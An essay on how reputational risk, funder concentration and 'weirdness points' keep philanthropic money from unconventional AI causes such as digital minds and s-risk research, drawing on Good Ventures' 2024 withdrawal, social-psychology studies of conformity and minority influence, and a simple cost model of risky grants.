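# Reputational risk and funder withdrawal as obstacles to unconventional AI causes

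## Unconventional AI causes and who pays for them

An unconventional cause is a problem proposed for charitable funding that most informed people find strange, premature or embarrassing when they first hear of it. The study of artificial intelligence (AI) has produced several. Some philosophers ask whether software could be conscious and whether people could wrong it. Other researchers study how advanced technology might lead to suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Many people who have looked closely at these problems think they matter, but often struggle to raise the money for a salary.

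Private donors are an obvious source of funding for unconventional AI causes. Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, are the largest donors to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview, Tuna pointed out that governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. A philanthropist faces fewer such constraints and can support unproven research for decades, even if it has little popular appeal. By that reasoning, working on a strange but important problem is close to an ideal use of a rich person's money. But donors also have reputations, which affect everything else they fund, and they sometimes decline to support such work.

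Grantmakers use the word "cause" more narrowly than most people do. *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2013) defines it roughly as a set of problems or opportunities where the people involved are likely to deal with one another and judging their work takes overlapping knowledge. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had found that he could not assess a project without knowing the field around it. He also concluded that a funder may have to commit to a cause before good projects appear, so a lack of ready projects does not show that money would be useless there. A funder considering a new cause that nobody has funded will see few applicants, and may decide against funding it for that reason, even though the lack of funding caused the shortage.

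### Four examples

Digital minds are AI systems or other software that might be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Researchers study what would count as evidence of experience in such a system, and what companies and lawmakers should do while nobody knows whether it has any. *Request for Proposals* (2026), a call for grant applications by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, warns that people could deny real evidence about a model's internal states, or feel so much sympathy for AI models that they block measures against risk.

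An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, says in *Facing Up to the Worst* that such suffering could come from the mass exploitation of artificial sentient beings or from a conflict between powerful AI systems that ends in retaliation. A dystopia counts only if the suffering becomes astronomical, for instance by spreading to other planets. The Center expects some readers to dismiss the subject as "weird, esoteric".

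Macrostrategy is research on which large-scale developments matter most for the long-run future. For example, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss AI agents and digital minds as grand challenges in preparing for very rapid AI progress, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. Such research often ends by identifying a new concern, so it is likely to lead to more unconventional causes and gives donors little to point to when asked what they funded.

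AI policy work aimed at the political right covers research and advocacy meant to inform how conservative politicians deal with AI. The work isn't strange, but it is sensitive because donors who get involved in partisan politics can make powerful enemies. A donor who avoids both this work and digital minds therefore cannot be reacting to strangeness alone.

### Donors and grantmakers

A traditional foundation both investigates possible grants and decides which to fund, but Tuna and Moskovitz separated these roles. As donors, they make the decisions. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates and recommends grants. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).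 It also advises other donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

Under this arrangement, a grantmaker's staff can believe in a cause and still have no money for it. In *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), for example, Alexander Berger, the grantmaker's chief executive, wrote that his staff had been interested in exploring research on the moral status of digital minds, but that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it and other interested donors should get in touch. A researcher turned down by such a grantmaker may not know whether the staff disliked the proposal or were not allowed to recommend it.

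Most of the early money for these causes came from people in or near effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money or effort does the most good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the movement itself among the things Tuna and Moskovitz have supported. Its members were early funders largely because of how they choose causes. Tuna recalled that most people had advised the couple to follow their passions, which did not get them very far. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the alternative of comparing causes by how much is at stake, how little attention they already get and whether more money could bring progress. Cancer, for instance, kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, so a dollar for tuberculosis research may well go further. A donor who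 reasons like this has a motive to look at problems that others avoid, since avoidance is one reason a problem gets little attention.

Some of the funding always came from outside the movement. The Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit in Boston, announced about $7 million for early research on making AI safe and beneficial. Most of it came from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 towards the programme.

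### From idea to funded field

A new cause tends to become a field in four steps. Someone writes essays about it, a few people get salaries to work on it, a grantmaker tries some first grants, and eventually a funder publishes an open call for applications. The steps overlap, and the salaries often depend on the grants.

Essays cost almost nothing, because a professor can write about an odd subject alongside other work. A cause can also stay at this stage for decades. Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* describes how papers that directly addressed the moral and legal standing of artificial beings in 1981, 1983, 1985 and 1988 stayed relatively obscure for many years. Later authors often seemed unaware of others with the same interests, even within a single line of research. The number of publications began to grow exponentially around the start of this century, though academic publishing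 as a whole was growing exponentially too. Whole books on the subject appeared only from about 2018, and Harris found a striking lack of specialised institutes, journals and conferences.

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, gives a clearer example of what institutes can do. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines its history for lessons that might apply to AI safety. In the 1960s new treatments and medical scandals raised questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Philanthropists paid for institutes where theologians and philosophers could work on them full time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.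 In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of medical schools did. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the obvious things and then "got lucky" in how much came of it, since doctors had left the subject open. Still, when courts and government commissions needed experts, they could turn to people who had worked on these questions for years.

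Large grantmakers usually investigate a cause in stages before committing to it. Coefficient Giving begins with a shallow investigation, interviewing experts and reading background material; in 2013 Karnofsky budgeted about 20 hours for one. If the cause looks promising, an investigator writes a longer review and sometimes makes exploratory grants. The organisation hires someone to lead a fund only after these stages, and the commitment lasts several years. Coefficient Giving notes that this commitment can help establish a neglected area as a legitimate priority and bring in other funders. It also ties the donor's name to the cause, so embarrassment starts to matter when the donor moves from a few small grants to a standing programme.

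Research on digital minds had little funding for several years. In September 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended $210,552 for a project on AI consciousness and moral status, to support postdoctoral researchers, students, publications and workshops (Good Ventures, *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). Two months later, another $237,931 went to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for work on the same questions (Open Philanthropy, *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). The two awards total less than $450,000. As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours estimated in *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* that perhaps a few dozen people were working on the questions it thought most important, and it knew of little dedicated funding.

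The first large open call on digital minds came in 2025, when Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund invited proposals on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. The equivalent for AI safety came a decade earlier, in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants. The digital minds call also came 44 years after the earliest of the obscure papers that Harris lists. Longview ran a second call in the summer of 2026, with typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year. In the announcement, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026) wrote that researchers had especially neglected the question of what it means to experience something as good or bad, compared with the question of whether AI systems are conscious.

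Money is scarcest in the middle of this path, after the essays and before the open call, where small sums can also decide whether anything further happens. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $250,000 to a side project of some students connected with Stanford, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first cohort of the programme that grew out of it, now ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and it reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. The original grant equals about 0.16 percent of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving put into technical AI safety research in 2025. Berger chose this case for his annual letter because it went well, and the letter gives no count of similar grants that led nowhere, so readers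 can't tell from it how often small early grants succeed.

S-risk work still operates on about that scale. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000 to secure and strengthen its team, and the Center depends entirely on individual donors. In digital minds, by contrast, Longview now thinks the main bottleneck is the small number of people in the field. Part of that shortage is probably due to the earlier lack of funding, since few people train for work that isn't funded.

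### Three reasons for an empty budget

Outsiders can't tell why a cause is unfunded just from its lack of funding. Funders may have considered the problem and judged it unimportant or too hard to make progress on. Berger was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but he changed his mind as measurements of AI capability kept rising. Evidence can change the minds of funders who refuse for these reasons, and if it never arrives, they may be right to refuse.

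A cause may also lack money because funders haven't noticed it. Lead poisoning causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, yet before 2024 it received only about $10–15 million of philanthropic money annually, while malaria and tuberculosis attracted around a hundred times more. Donors have no reason to be embarrassed about funding work on lead. A fund that Coefficient Giving launched with several partners spent $42 million on the problem in its first year. Lack of attention was only part of the difficulty, since Tuna regrets that her own side identified lead as a possible focus in 2019 and then waited, partly for more data. But once someone had made the case in public, other donors had little reason to stay away.

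A funder may also think the work valuable but not want to be associated with it. The association can bring criticism or alienate allies whom the donor needs for something else. The work can also take up bandwidth, meaning the time, attention, energy and political capital that a grant requires beyond the money. When Good Ventures withdrew from several areas in June 2024, it stated that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work and that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded. It also wanted strategies on which its leaders "feel more bought in", so its reasons probably included doubt about some of the work as well as reluctance to take on these burdens. Even the donor may struggle to separate the two, because it is easy to think less of a cause that is tiresome to defend. Publicity, which helped with lead, can make these problems worse by making the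 donor's association with the cause more visible.

This third situation is the main concern here, and five forces contribute to it. "Weirdness points" refers to the idea that an audience will tolerate only so many strange views from one person or group, so each new one makes the others harder to hold. Reputational spillover occurs when one project damages the standing of other projects, causes or funders associated with it. Funder concentration means that a field's money comes from one or a few sources, so one uncomfortable donor can end a whole line of work. Researchers may also hold back the arguments that would persuade a funder because they fear information hazards, the harms that can come from spreading true information. Finally, a field that seeks money and attention too early can make a poor first impression that later, better work has to overcome.

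## Weirdness points and the limited budget for strange views

The best-known account of weirdness points is Peter Wildeford's *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). Wildeford wrote it for effective altruists who wanted to win over their friends, after hearing the phrase many times without finding a proper explanation of it. The essay is short and informal, but posts on the movement's online forum still linked to it in 2025.

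### The argument

Wildeford argues that people are less likely to believe a claim that sounds odd, even when the evidence is overwhelming, and that they doubt it even more if few others believe it. He also cites the halo effect, the tendency to let one impression of a person influence all the others. A listener who finds one of a speaker's views strange will tend to find the speaker strange in general. The effect also works in reverse, so someone who seems normal in most respects can make an odd belief seem more normal. Wildeford concludes that a speaker's allowance for strangeness is limited, like money, and that the speaker should spend it where it does the most good.

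His example is someone who asks friends to give half their income to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, and also to become vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders. He expects the friends to resist, and thinks the person would have much more success by picking one of these ideas and pushing it. He also advises readers to dress conventionally, start with small requests, and favour ordinary policies that are almost as good as radical ones. For instance, reforming a tax credit for low earners would help poor Americans without sounding as strange as a universal basic income.

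Wildeford applied the same reasoning to the movement as a whole, suggesting that it might leave AI risk to MIRI while 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, said little about it. That suggestion looks worse in hindsight. Anyone who limited their advocacy for strange causes in 2014 might well have held back on AI safety, which Coefficient Giving now funds on a large scale.

He had doubts about the argument from the start. He wrote that the evidence was not all that strong, that he had not spent much time on it, and that he would probably make only minor changes to his own life. He asked for a literature review and for market research on how strange outsiders found each of the movement's beliefs. Even good evidence for both biases would show only that people discount odd claims and think less of whoever makes them, not that they have a fixed amount of tolerance that runs out. Whether a speaker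 should ration odd views depends on how much a second one harms the speaker's credibility after the first, and evidence for the two biases would not measure that.

"Weird" also covers several complaints. One commenter pointed out that listeners may find a speaker unprofessional, untrustworthy or unrealistic, and that each problem needs its own remedy. Wearing a suit helps a speaker look professional but does little about the other two problems. Wildeford replied that this analysis was worth adopting in place of his own. For someone seeking money to study digital minds, trust is probably the main difficulty, because a donor may doubt the judgement of a person who takes conscious software seriously. A record of being right about ordinary questions would probably help more than softer language.

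### Earning the right to be odd

A reader told Wildeford that social psychologists already had a name for his idea, "idiosyncrasy credits". The psychologist Edwin Hollander developed the concept to explain how people can expect leaders to uphold their group's norms yet also let them change those norms. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that the two happen at different times. A new member builds up good impressions by meeting the group's expectations and doing useful work. Hollander called these impressions credit, and defined it in practice by how far a person can depart from the group's expectations before the others impose sanctions. The group no longer sees someone whose credit reaches zero as a member.

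People gain credit by being good at the group's main task, but they can also gain it through unrelated qualities such as friendliness or high status elsewhere. Recent odd behaviour reduces it, especially if the behaviour is serious or frequent. Hollander thought that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same act, and that each person has a separate balance in every group they belong to. A philosopher who studies machine consciousness could therefore have plenty of credit among colleagues and almost none with legislators.

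Wildeford's title refers to a set amount, but Hollander's balance rises and falls, and much of his paper concerns how people raise it. He also thought that leaders may break rules that bind ordinary members, but lose credit if they fail to do what the group expects of a leader. If the group wants innovation, a leader who avoids risks can lose status. Something similar could apply to philanthropists. Tuna argued that they can take risks that governments and businesses can't, and people who agree with her may think less of a donor who funds only respectable work. The penalty is probably small, since few people notice the grants that a foundation didn't make.

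The 1958 paper is theoretical, but Hollander and others later ran experiments on how much freedom groups give their leaders. In *Leadership Dynamics*, Hollander (1978) described several that compared elected leaders with appointed ones. In one, leaders could accept or reject their group's decisions about the problems of a city called Colossus. Elected leaders rejected the decisions about 50 percent more often than appointed leaders did, which Hollander took as a sign that they felt freer to deviate. In another, twelve groups of four male students worked on the same kind of problem and then heard that they had done well or badly. Elected leaders had more influence than appointed ones, and their influence grew in groups that heard they had done badly, apparently because the group united behind them. In a follow-up experiment, this boost was brief, and groups that saw no sign of greater success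 deposed the leader.

This kind of credit works somewhat like a loan. Hollander wrote that people tolerate a leader's unusual choices at first, but are more willing to blame the leader if things go wrong. This is a problem for unconventional AI causes because their results come slowly. Someone who funds research on digital minds may wait decades to learn whether it helped, and so has few chances to regain any credit they lost by funding it.

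High status does not always protect people either. Wahrman, in *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, tried to explain why researchers had found that high-status members who broke norms were barely punished in some cases and punished more harshly than anyone else in others. The outcome may depend partly on whether they seem loyal. Hollander and Julian (1968), in *Contemporary Trends in the Analysis of Leadership Processes*, cited a study of 72 men who had spent a year together in the Antarctic. The men's favourite leaders closely resembled their favourite followers, except that the leaders seemed more committed to the group. Hollander thought that such commitment helps leaders keep their status when they break norms, but the Antarctic study found only a correlation between seeming committed and being liked as a leader. This research also concerns small groups whose members dealt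 with one another directly, so it is a weak guide to how a government official will react to a foundation they have barely heard of.

### When a strange view gets through

Credits and weirdness points both concern the standing of the person who holds a strange view, which is separate from whether the view spreads. Solomon Asch's famous experiments in the 1950s showed how strongly a majority can influence one person. Participants had to say which of several lines matched another, after hearing confederates of the experimenter agree on a plainly wrong answer. On average, they went along with the wrong answer in 32 percent of those trials, according to *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter on small groups.

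Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) reversed this arrangement by putting the confederates in the minority. In each group, four real participants and two confederates looked at 36 blue slides and named the colour aloud. The sample was 172 women, according to the study-notes site tutor2u. When the confederates called every slide green, 8.42 percent of participants' answers were "green", and 32 percent of participants gave that answer at least once. When the confederates called only 24 of the slides green, the share of "green" answers fell to 1.25 percent. Participants later judged ambiguous blue-green slides alone, and those who had heard consistent dissent were especially likely to call them green. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) noted that people who had resisted the minority view in front of the group were even more likely to change their later answers than people who had adopted it.

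A speaker who looks only for visible agreement could therefore underestimate the effect of a strange view. The confederates' consistency also mattered a great deal, which is a reason to be wary of advice to tone down strange views. But the confederates held only one odd opinion, and the participants had no stake in the colour of a slide. The result is compatible with Wildeford's advice to choose one strange idea and push it.

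People with something at stake are harder for a minority to persuade. Maass and two colleagues (1992) gave students arguments for a compulsory final exam for all graduating seniors and attributed them to either a majority or a minority of students on campus. If the exam was to start in nine years, long after the students had left, they found the minority's case more persuasive. If it was to start in one year, the minority's case mostly led them to think of objections, and their opinions didn't change. Arguments about digital minds may likewise persuade philosophers more easily than AI companies, which might have to change their products.

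Dissenters also lose standing, even when they have some influence. Schachter (1951) placed confederates in student clubs that had to decide what to do with a juvenile delinquent. One confederate always opposed the majority, usually by demanding a long jail sentence when the others wanted counselling. Members later nominated this person for the lowly correspondence committee more often than chance would predict, and for the prestigious executive committee less often. A confederate who disagreed at first and then joined the majority did as well as one who had agreed from the start. Dissent can apparently change minds while harming the dissenter, but the idea of weirdness points combines these effects into a single loss. Someone who cares more about an idea than about their own standing might reasonably accept the harm.

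Maass and Clark (1983) found a similar split between public and private opinion. Participants read summaries of a discussion about gay rights in which four people took one side and one took the other. Those who expected the group to learn their opinions moved towards the majority's view, while those who expected their opinions to stay private moved towards the dissenter's. A donor who privately thinks work on digital minds is valuable, but doesn't want to be seen paying for it, is in much the same position.

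### What a second strange view costs

In 2015, Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, described several models of how audiences react to strangeness. In the simplest, people dislike odd traits, so oddness is a fault like laziness and needs no special budget. A budget makes more sense if people copy those they admire, because each odd trait then makes a speaker less admirable and their support for every other odd idea count for less.

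The number of people a second strange view drives away depends on how many of those who object to it have already left because of the first. Suppose that two strange views would each drive away 30 people from an audience of 100. If nobody objects to both, 40 people remain after hearing them. Each person who objects to both raises that number by one, because subtracting 30 twice counts that person twice.

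| Who objects to the second view | Left after one view | Left after both | Lost to the second view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who accepted the first | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| 30 percent of people, whatever they thought of the first | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| The same people who objected to the first | 70 | 70 | 0 |

If the losses are independent, as in the middle row, each new view drives away fewer people than the last: 30, then 21, then about 15. The budget would run out only if listeners forgave one or two odd views and then decided that the speaker was a crank. Such listeners surely exist, but the halo effect alone doesn't show that they are common.

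A smaller audience can also be worth having because, as Grace noted, the people who stay hear about two subjects. Suppose the second view is worth *v* times as much as the first. A speaker who raises only the first reaches 70 people. If the losses are independent, 49 people stay to hear both, so raising both is better when 49 × (1 + *v*) is more than 70. The second view must therefore be worth more than about 43 percent as much as the first. If no one objects to both views, the threshold rises to 75 percent. If exactly the same people object to both, a second view of any value is worth adding.

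These thresholds are probably too low. They are based on the assumptions that listeners give each subject as much attention as they would give a single subject, and that listeners who leave do no damage. Grace thought both assumptions could be wrong, because people who dislike a speaker often come to dislike the speaker's causes too.

Grace expected objections to political views to overlap. Someone who has called for abolishing the minimum wage has already lost most of the people who would object to their other free-market policies. Objections to work on digital minds and s-risks probably overlap too, since both require taking seriously the idea that software could suffer. AI policy work aimed at the political right is likely to put off different people. A funder that already supports research on digital minds might therefore add s-risk research with little further harm to its reputation,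 while conservative policy work might harm it nearly as much as if the funder had no other unconventional causes. This is a guess, and checking it would take the kind of market research that Wildeford wanted.

Strange views repel some people but attract others. Grace argued that a trait 90 percent of people dislike can still help someone who needs a few people to like them a great deal, such as the founder of an experimental research organisation looking for money. The same trait would hurt someone who needs most people to find them acceptable. The Center for Reducing Suffering could reach its modest fundraising target with a handful of committed donors. A campaign for an AI law needs a majority of legislators, so strange views that help it raise money could also prevent the law from passing.

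A person can also change audiences. In another of Grace's models, strangeness depends on the people nearby, so someone who acts as they wish will lose those who object and keep those who don't. This loss happens once, and it makes sense to get it over with quickly. Researchers who write mainly for one another can probably work this way, but they may be left with only readers who already agree with them.

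### Whether the budget is fixed

Many readers objected to the word "set" in Wildeford's title. One argued that speakers can be as strange as they like, but the stranger they are, the less people will listen. On this view, weirdness is an ordinary disadvantage that is sometimes worth accepting, and someone who becomes odder in one respect needn't become more conventional in another. Wildeford agreed with much of the criticism. He said he had meant the argument to apply only to advocacy, and that people could earn points as well as spend them.

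In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, the writer known as Gwern suggests earning weirdness points by polishing one's work, affiliating with prestigious institutions, and presenting unfamiliar ideas in a conventional form. Gwern compares the philosopher Nick Bostrom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. They wrote about many of the same ideas, but Yudkowsky attracted much more mockery, and Gwern thinks Bostrom benefited enormously from his association with Oxford. The evidence is thin, consisting mostly of three of Yudkowsky's stories and Gwern's impressions of how readers reacted, and Gwern concedes that people may simply dislike marginal theories.

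Allies can also share the reputational risk of strange views. One commenter on Wildeford's essay proposed that the head of a major organisation should avoid using up the audience's tolerance for such views, while a researcher with no public role could exceed it if others later clarified and softened the arguments. The commenter thought Bostrom and the astronomer Martin Rees had done this for Yudkowsky by lending their academic prestige to similar ideas. Another commenter pointed out that radicals can make moderates look reasonable, as vegans do for vegetarians. But a radical's bad reputation can also spread to moderate allies.

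Ideas also become less strange over time. Wildeford's examples of weird ideas in 2014 included a universal basic income. A commenter later cited a European survey, published in 2016, in which 58 percent of respondents were at least somewhat familiar with the idea and 64 percent said they would vote for it. By 2022 Wildeford had also changed his mind about the movement. He wrote that it now had enough credibility to be strange, and he favoured "keeping EA weird". He thought strangeness had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk and digital sentience, and he wasn't sure that his essay had done more good than harm. His change of mind fits Hollander's theory that people conform first and deviate later.

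Other critics thought that sounding normal was a poor way to attract the people who mattered most. One argued that early supporters such as Elon Musk judged ideas on their content and would hardly listen to anyone without some unorthodox views. Wildeford replied that famous people can get away with being openly weird because of their achievements, but ordinary members of the movement can't. That doesn't answer the objection, which is about how potential supporters react to weird views. Still, the critic's examples are all people who did become interested, and nobody can count the potential donors who heard something odd and quietly left.

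Trying to limit how strange they seem can also harm people. One commenter already feared being disliked for being odd when they joined the movement. After reading about weirdness points, they began to feel that every odd thing they did made the world worse. They worried that the idea would be hardest on people who stand out for reasons they can't control, such as neurodivergence or an unusual appearance.

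People who hide an opinion for long enough may stop holding it. In interviews afterwards, a few of Asch's participants who had conformed said they had seen the wrong line as a match. About half of the rest had seen the lines correctly but decided, after hearing the others, that they must be mistaken. Someone who keeps quiet about digital minds to protect another cause could similarly lose confidence in the subject without meeting any new argument against it. Grace added that people who conceal what they care about get less useful feedback and can look flaky when they change course. Someone who talks about foreign aid and then switches to space travel will confuse their audience unless they have said all along that they are looking for whatever does the most good.

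### Speaking, investigating and funding

Wildeford's rule is about what people say to an audience. It gives much less reason to avoid researching a strange subject privately, because an audience can't think less of someone for research it doesn't know about. A grantmaker could carry out a shallow investigation of digital minds and never publish the result. Following the rule even requires such research, because speakers who want to save their audience's tolerance for the most important strange idea have to study strange ideas to find out which one that is.

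Dissent may also make people better at searching. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) asked groups of six, some of whom were confederates, to find a standard figure hidden within other figures. Participants copied the confederates' answers more often when the confederates were a majority of four than when they were a minority of two. But participants who heard a minority found more correct answers that the confederates hadn't mentioned, and made no more mistakes. A research team that discourages odd suggestions to protect its image could lose good ideas unrelated to those suggestions. The comparison is loose because choosing a cause, unlike finding a hidden figure, has no right answer that can be checked.

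A funder can't keep its interests private for long, because grantmakers often publish their awards and researchers want to publish their papers. But a small academic study attracts much less attention than a public campaign, so a funder that judges research as if it were campaigning will overestimate the reputational risk of studying a strange idea.

A funder's portfolio also differs from one person's opinions. The halo effect applies to a speaker because listeners hear several views from the same person. A funder's grants go to many people, who address different audiences and have their own standing with each, and few outsiders see the whole list. If Hollander was right that people have a separate balance in every group, the reputational harm from ten strange grants could also stay mostly separate. It would add up only if people judged the grantees by their common funder, or the funder by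 its grantees.

Funders can also tolerate more failures than speakers can. A speaker who makes ten strange claims and is wrong about nine will lose most listeners' trust, while a funder that makes ten strange grants may do very well if nine lead nowhere and one starts an important field. A funder that chose each grant by how sensible it sounded would have less embarrassing failures, but might also reject the grant that would have succeeded.

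Large funders have some reasons to be more careful than individuals. They are more visible and may need the goodwill of officials or other donors for their work on several causes. Hollander's research suggests that a leader who takes an unusual course gets more of the blame when it fails. A large donor might therefore accept the case for studying digital minds and still want to limit how many such causes it is publicly linked to.

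A large funder's silence also matters more than that of one speaker among many. When one speaker avoids a strange subject, others can still raise it. If every speaker saves their audience's tolerance for the same top priority, nobody raises the rest, and a funder that provides most of a field's money can cause this alone. Asch's line-judging experiments give some idea of how much one supporter can matter. When a single confederate always gave the correct answer, participants conformed in 5.5 percent of trials, compared with 32 percent in the original experiment. When that confederate began with correct answers but later joined the majority, the rate was 28.5 percent. Judging lines is much easier than judging a research field, but a donor who dislikes standing alone may also find it easier to support a strange cause when someone else openly does, and harder once that person has left.

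## How reputational damage spreads between projects, causes and funders

Reputational damage can spread from a grantee to its donor, from a donor to its grantees, and from one cause to others associated with it. This reputational spillover can harm people who don't hold the unconventional view in question and have never heard of the project that caused offence.

### From grantee to donor

In the public discussion that followed Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024, Moskovitz gave an example of how a grantee's other activities can damage a funder's reputation. In 2019 he and Tuna had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city blamed the couple for backing Boudin, though Moskovitz said he hadn't voted for him. The couple published a statement explaining the connection, which helped a little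 but did not change what most people believed.

More careful vetting would probably not have prevented this. The grantee supported Boudin after the grant, so an investigator would have had to predict the group's future politics as well as judge the project. The story is also easier to repeat than the correction, which requires listeners to care what a grant was for. But this is Moskovitz's own account, and he did not mention losing a partner or an ally over it. It shows that donors can be blamed for things they didn't fund, but not how much that blame harms their other work.

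A donor could try to avoid blame by giving money to an independent organisation that chooses the final recipients. Moskovitz once proposed this, imagining that he could tell critics the decision wasn't his, but his team told him it was naive to expect them to accept that. Critics can reply that the donor chose the intermediary and could have chosen another. The arrangement may even look like an attempt to hide something. Oliver Habryka, whose non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong, agreed that adding intermediaries would not protect the donor's reputation, and thought that using them to disguise an association would damage trust. He still favoured a large endowment for an independent grantmaker, because it would give someone other than the donor real control over decisions.

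Funders can also be associated with projects they refuse to fund. Another participant pointed out that journalists described Lighthaven, Lightcone's event venue, as an effective altruist one even if Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for it. Sharing a cause with other donors may work better than hiding behind an intermediary, since several funders can divide the work of explaining it and answering critics. The first large open call on digital minds had three funders, so none of them had to defend the subject alone.

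Habryka also doubted that donors need to defend everything they pay for. He argued that billionaires buy yachts, seemingly without much effect on the rest of their lives. The comparison is imperfect because people see a grant, unlike a yacht, as an endorsement. But some of the burden that donors feel may come from trying to answer every critic.

### From donor to grantee

A donor's critics can also turn against its grantees. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, about a planned AI research partnership with the RAND Corporation. The news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* described RAND, a large and long-established think tank, as tied to technology billionaires and the "controversial" effective altruism movement. The lawmakers themselves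 complained that the agency had not been transparent or announced a competitive process for its grants, and they questioned the quality of outside research on AI safety. These complaints would be fair whoever funded RAND. The donors' reputation may have made the complaints more newsworthy, but the case doesn't show that it caused them.

Grantees with a common donor can also look like parts of a single campaign. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy. Fellows went on to jobs in federal departments, congressional committees and think tanks, including RAND. Each may have reached their own conclusions about AI, but a reporter who traces the funding will find that several people who seemed independent had the same donor.

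More recently, Crozier (2026) applied this reasoning to allies of the AI developer Anthropic, reporting in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that they were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. The quotation marks around "independent" in the headline suggest that the organisations are not. Readers have good reason to want to know who funds a warning, but the grantee is harmed when they don't also ask whether the warning is correct.

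A small group working on digital minds has little protection when a donor's reputation suffers. RAND has a long record that people can weigh against its ties to any one donor, while a new institute may be known mainly for who funds it. A respected donor can also make an odd subject look more serious, but the institute then depends on the donor's reputation as well as its money.

### From one cause to another

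Damage can also pass between causes that share no staff or projects. Moskovitz worried that work on digital minds would lead people to think AI safety is mainly about machines becoming conscious and turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. Most AI safety researchers worry about systems that could cause a catastrophe whether or not they are conscious. A legislator who confuses the two concerns might dismiss a sensible proposal as science fiction. Moskovitz later objected when readers reduced his concern to public relations, and said he hadn't meant to argue against the digital minds work.

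For reputational damage to spread from one cause to another, a legislator has to have heard of both, see them as related and think less of one because of the other. A shared funder makes the connection easier to see, as do shared conferences, researchers and vocabulary. Digital minds and AI safety would still be linked by their subject even if they had separate donors. A donor that leaves one cause can therefore distance itself from that cause without doing much for the reputation of the other.

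Organisations can sometimes loosen these links. One participant in the 2024 discussion said that research on wild animal welfare began among effective altruists and at first carried a high risk of embarrassment. The participant thought that the field's main organisation now looked like an ordinary wildlife research group to almost anyone outside the movement. The organisation would not have existed without the stranger early work. Digital minds researchers might similarly become part of ordinary psychology and computer science departments, though people are less used to caring about software than about animals.

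### When a risky grant is still worth making

A simple calculation can show when the risk of spillover should stop a grant. Suppose a funder can spend *g* dollars on a risky grant or on its marginal grant, the least valuable one it would otherwise make. If the risky grant does *m* times as much good per dollar, choosing it gains (*m* − 1)*g*, measured in dollars of marginal grants. Let *p* be the chance that the grant causes a scandal, *V* the value of the funder's whole programme, and *f* the share of that value that a scandal would destroy. The risky grant is worth making if

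(*m* − 1)*g* > *p* × *f* × *V*

The table shows how good a risky grant to an unconventional cause would have to be to justify the risk to a hypothetical $400 million programme. That amount is about two and a half times what Coefficient Giving put into technical AI safety research in 2025.

| Chance of a scandal (*p*) | Share of value lost (*f*) | Expected loss | Required *m* for a $2 million grant | Required *m* for a $200,000 grant |
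|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | $200,000 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5% | 5% | $1 million | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10% | 10% | $4 million | 3 | 21 |

A $2 million grant must be at least 10 percent better than the marginal grant under the mildest assumptions, and at least three times as good under the worst. Both sets of assumptions sound reasonable, and the calculation can't be used to determine which is right.

People who know the field well disagree about the risk. Habryka said he would be very surprised if research on digital minds harmed anyone's reputation much, because he thought intelligent people would see why someone might study the question. Another participant had found that even highly educated friends thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems, and could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people who put robots ahead of suffering humans. The $2 million grant is probably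 an easy choice if Habryka is right, but it may need to be exceptional if the other participant is.

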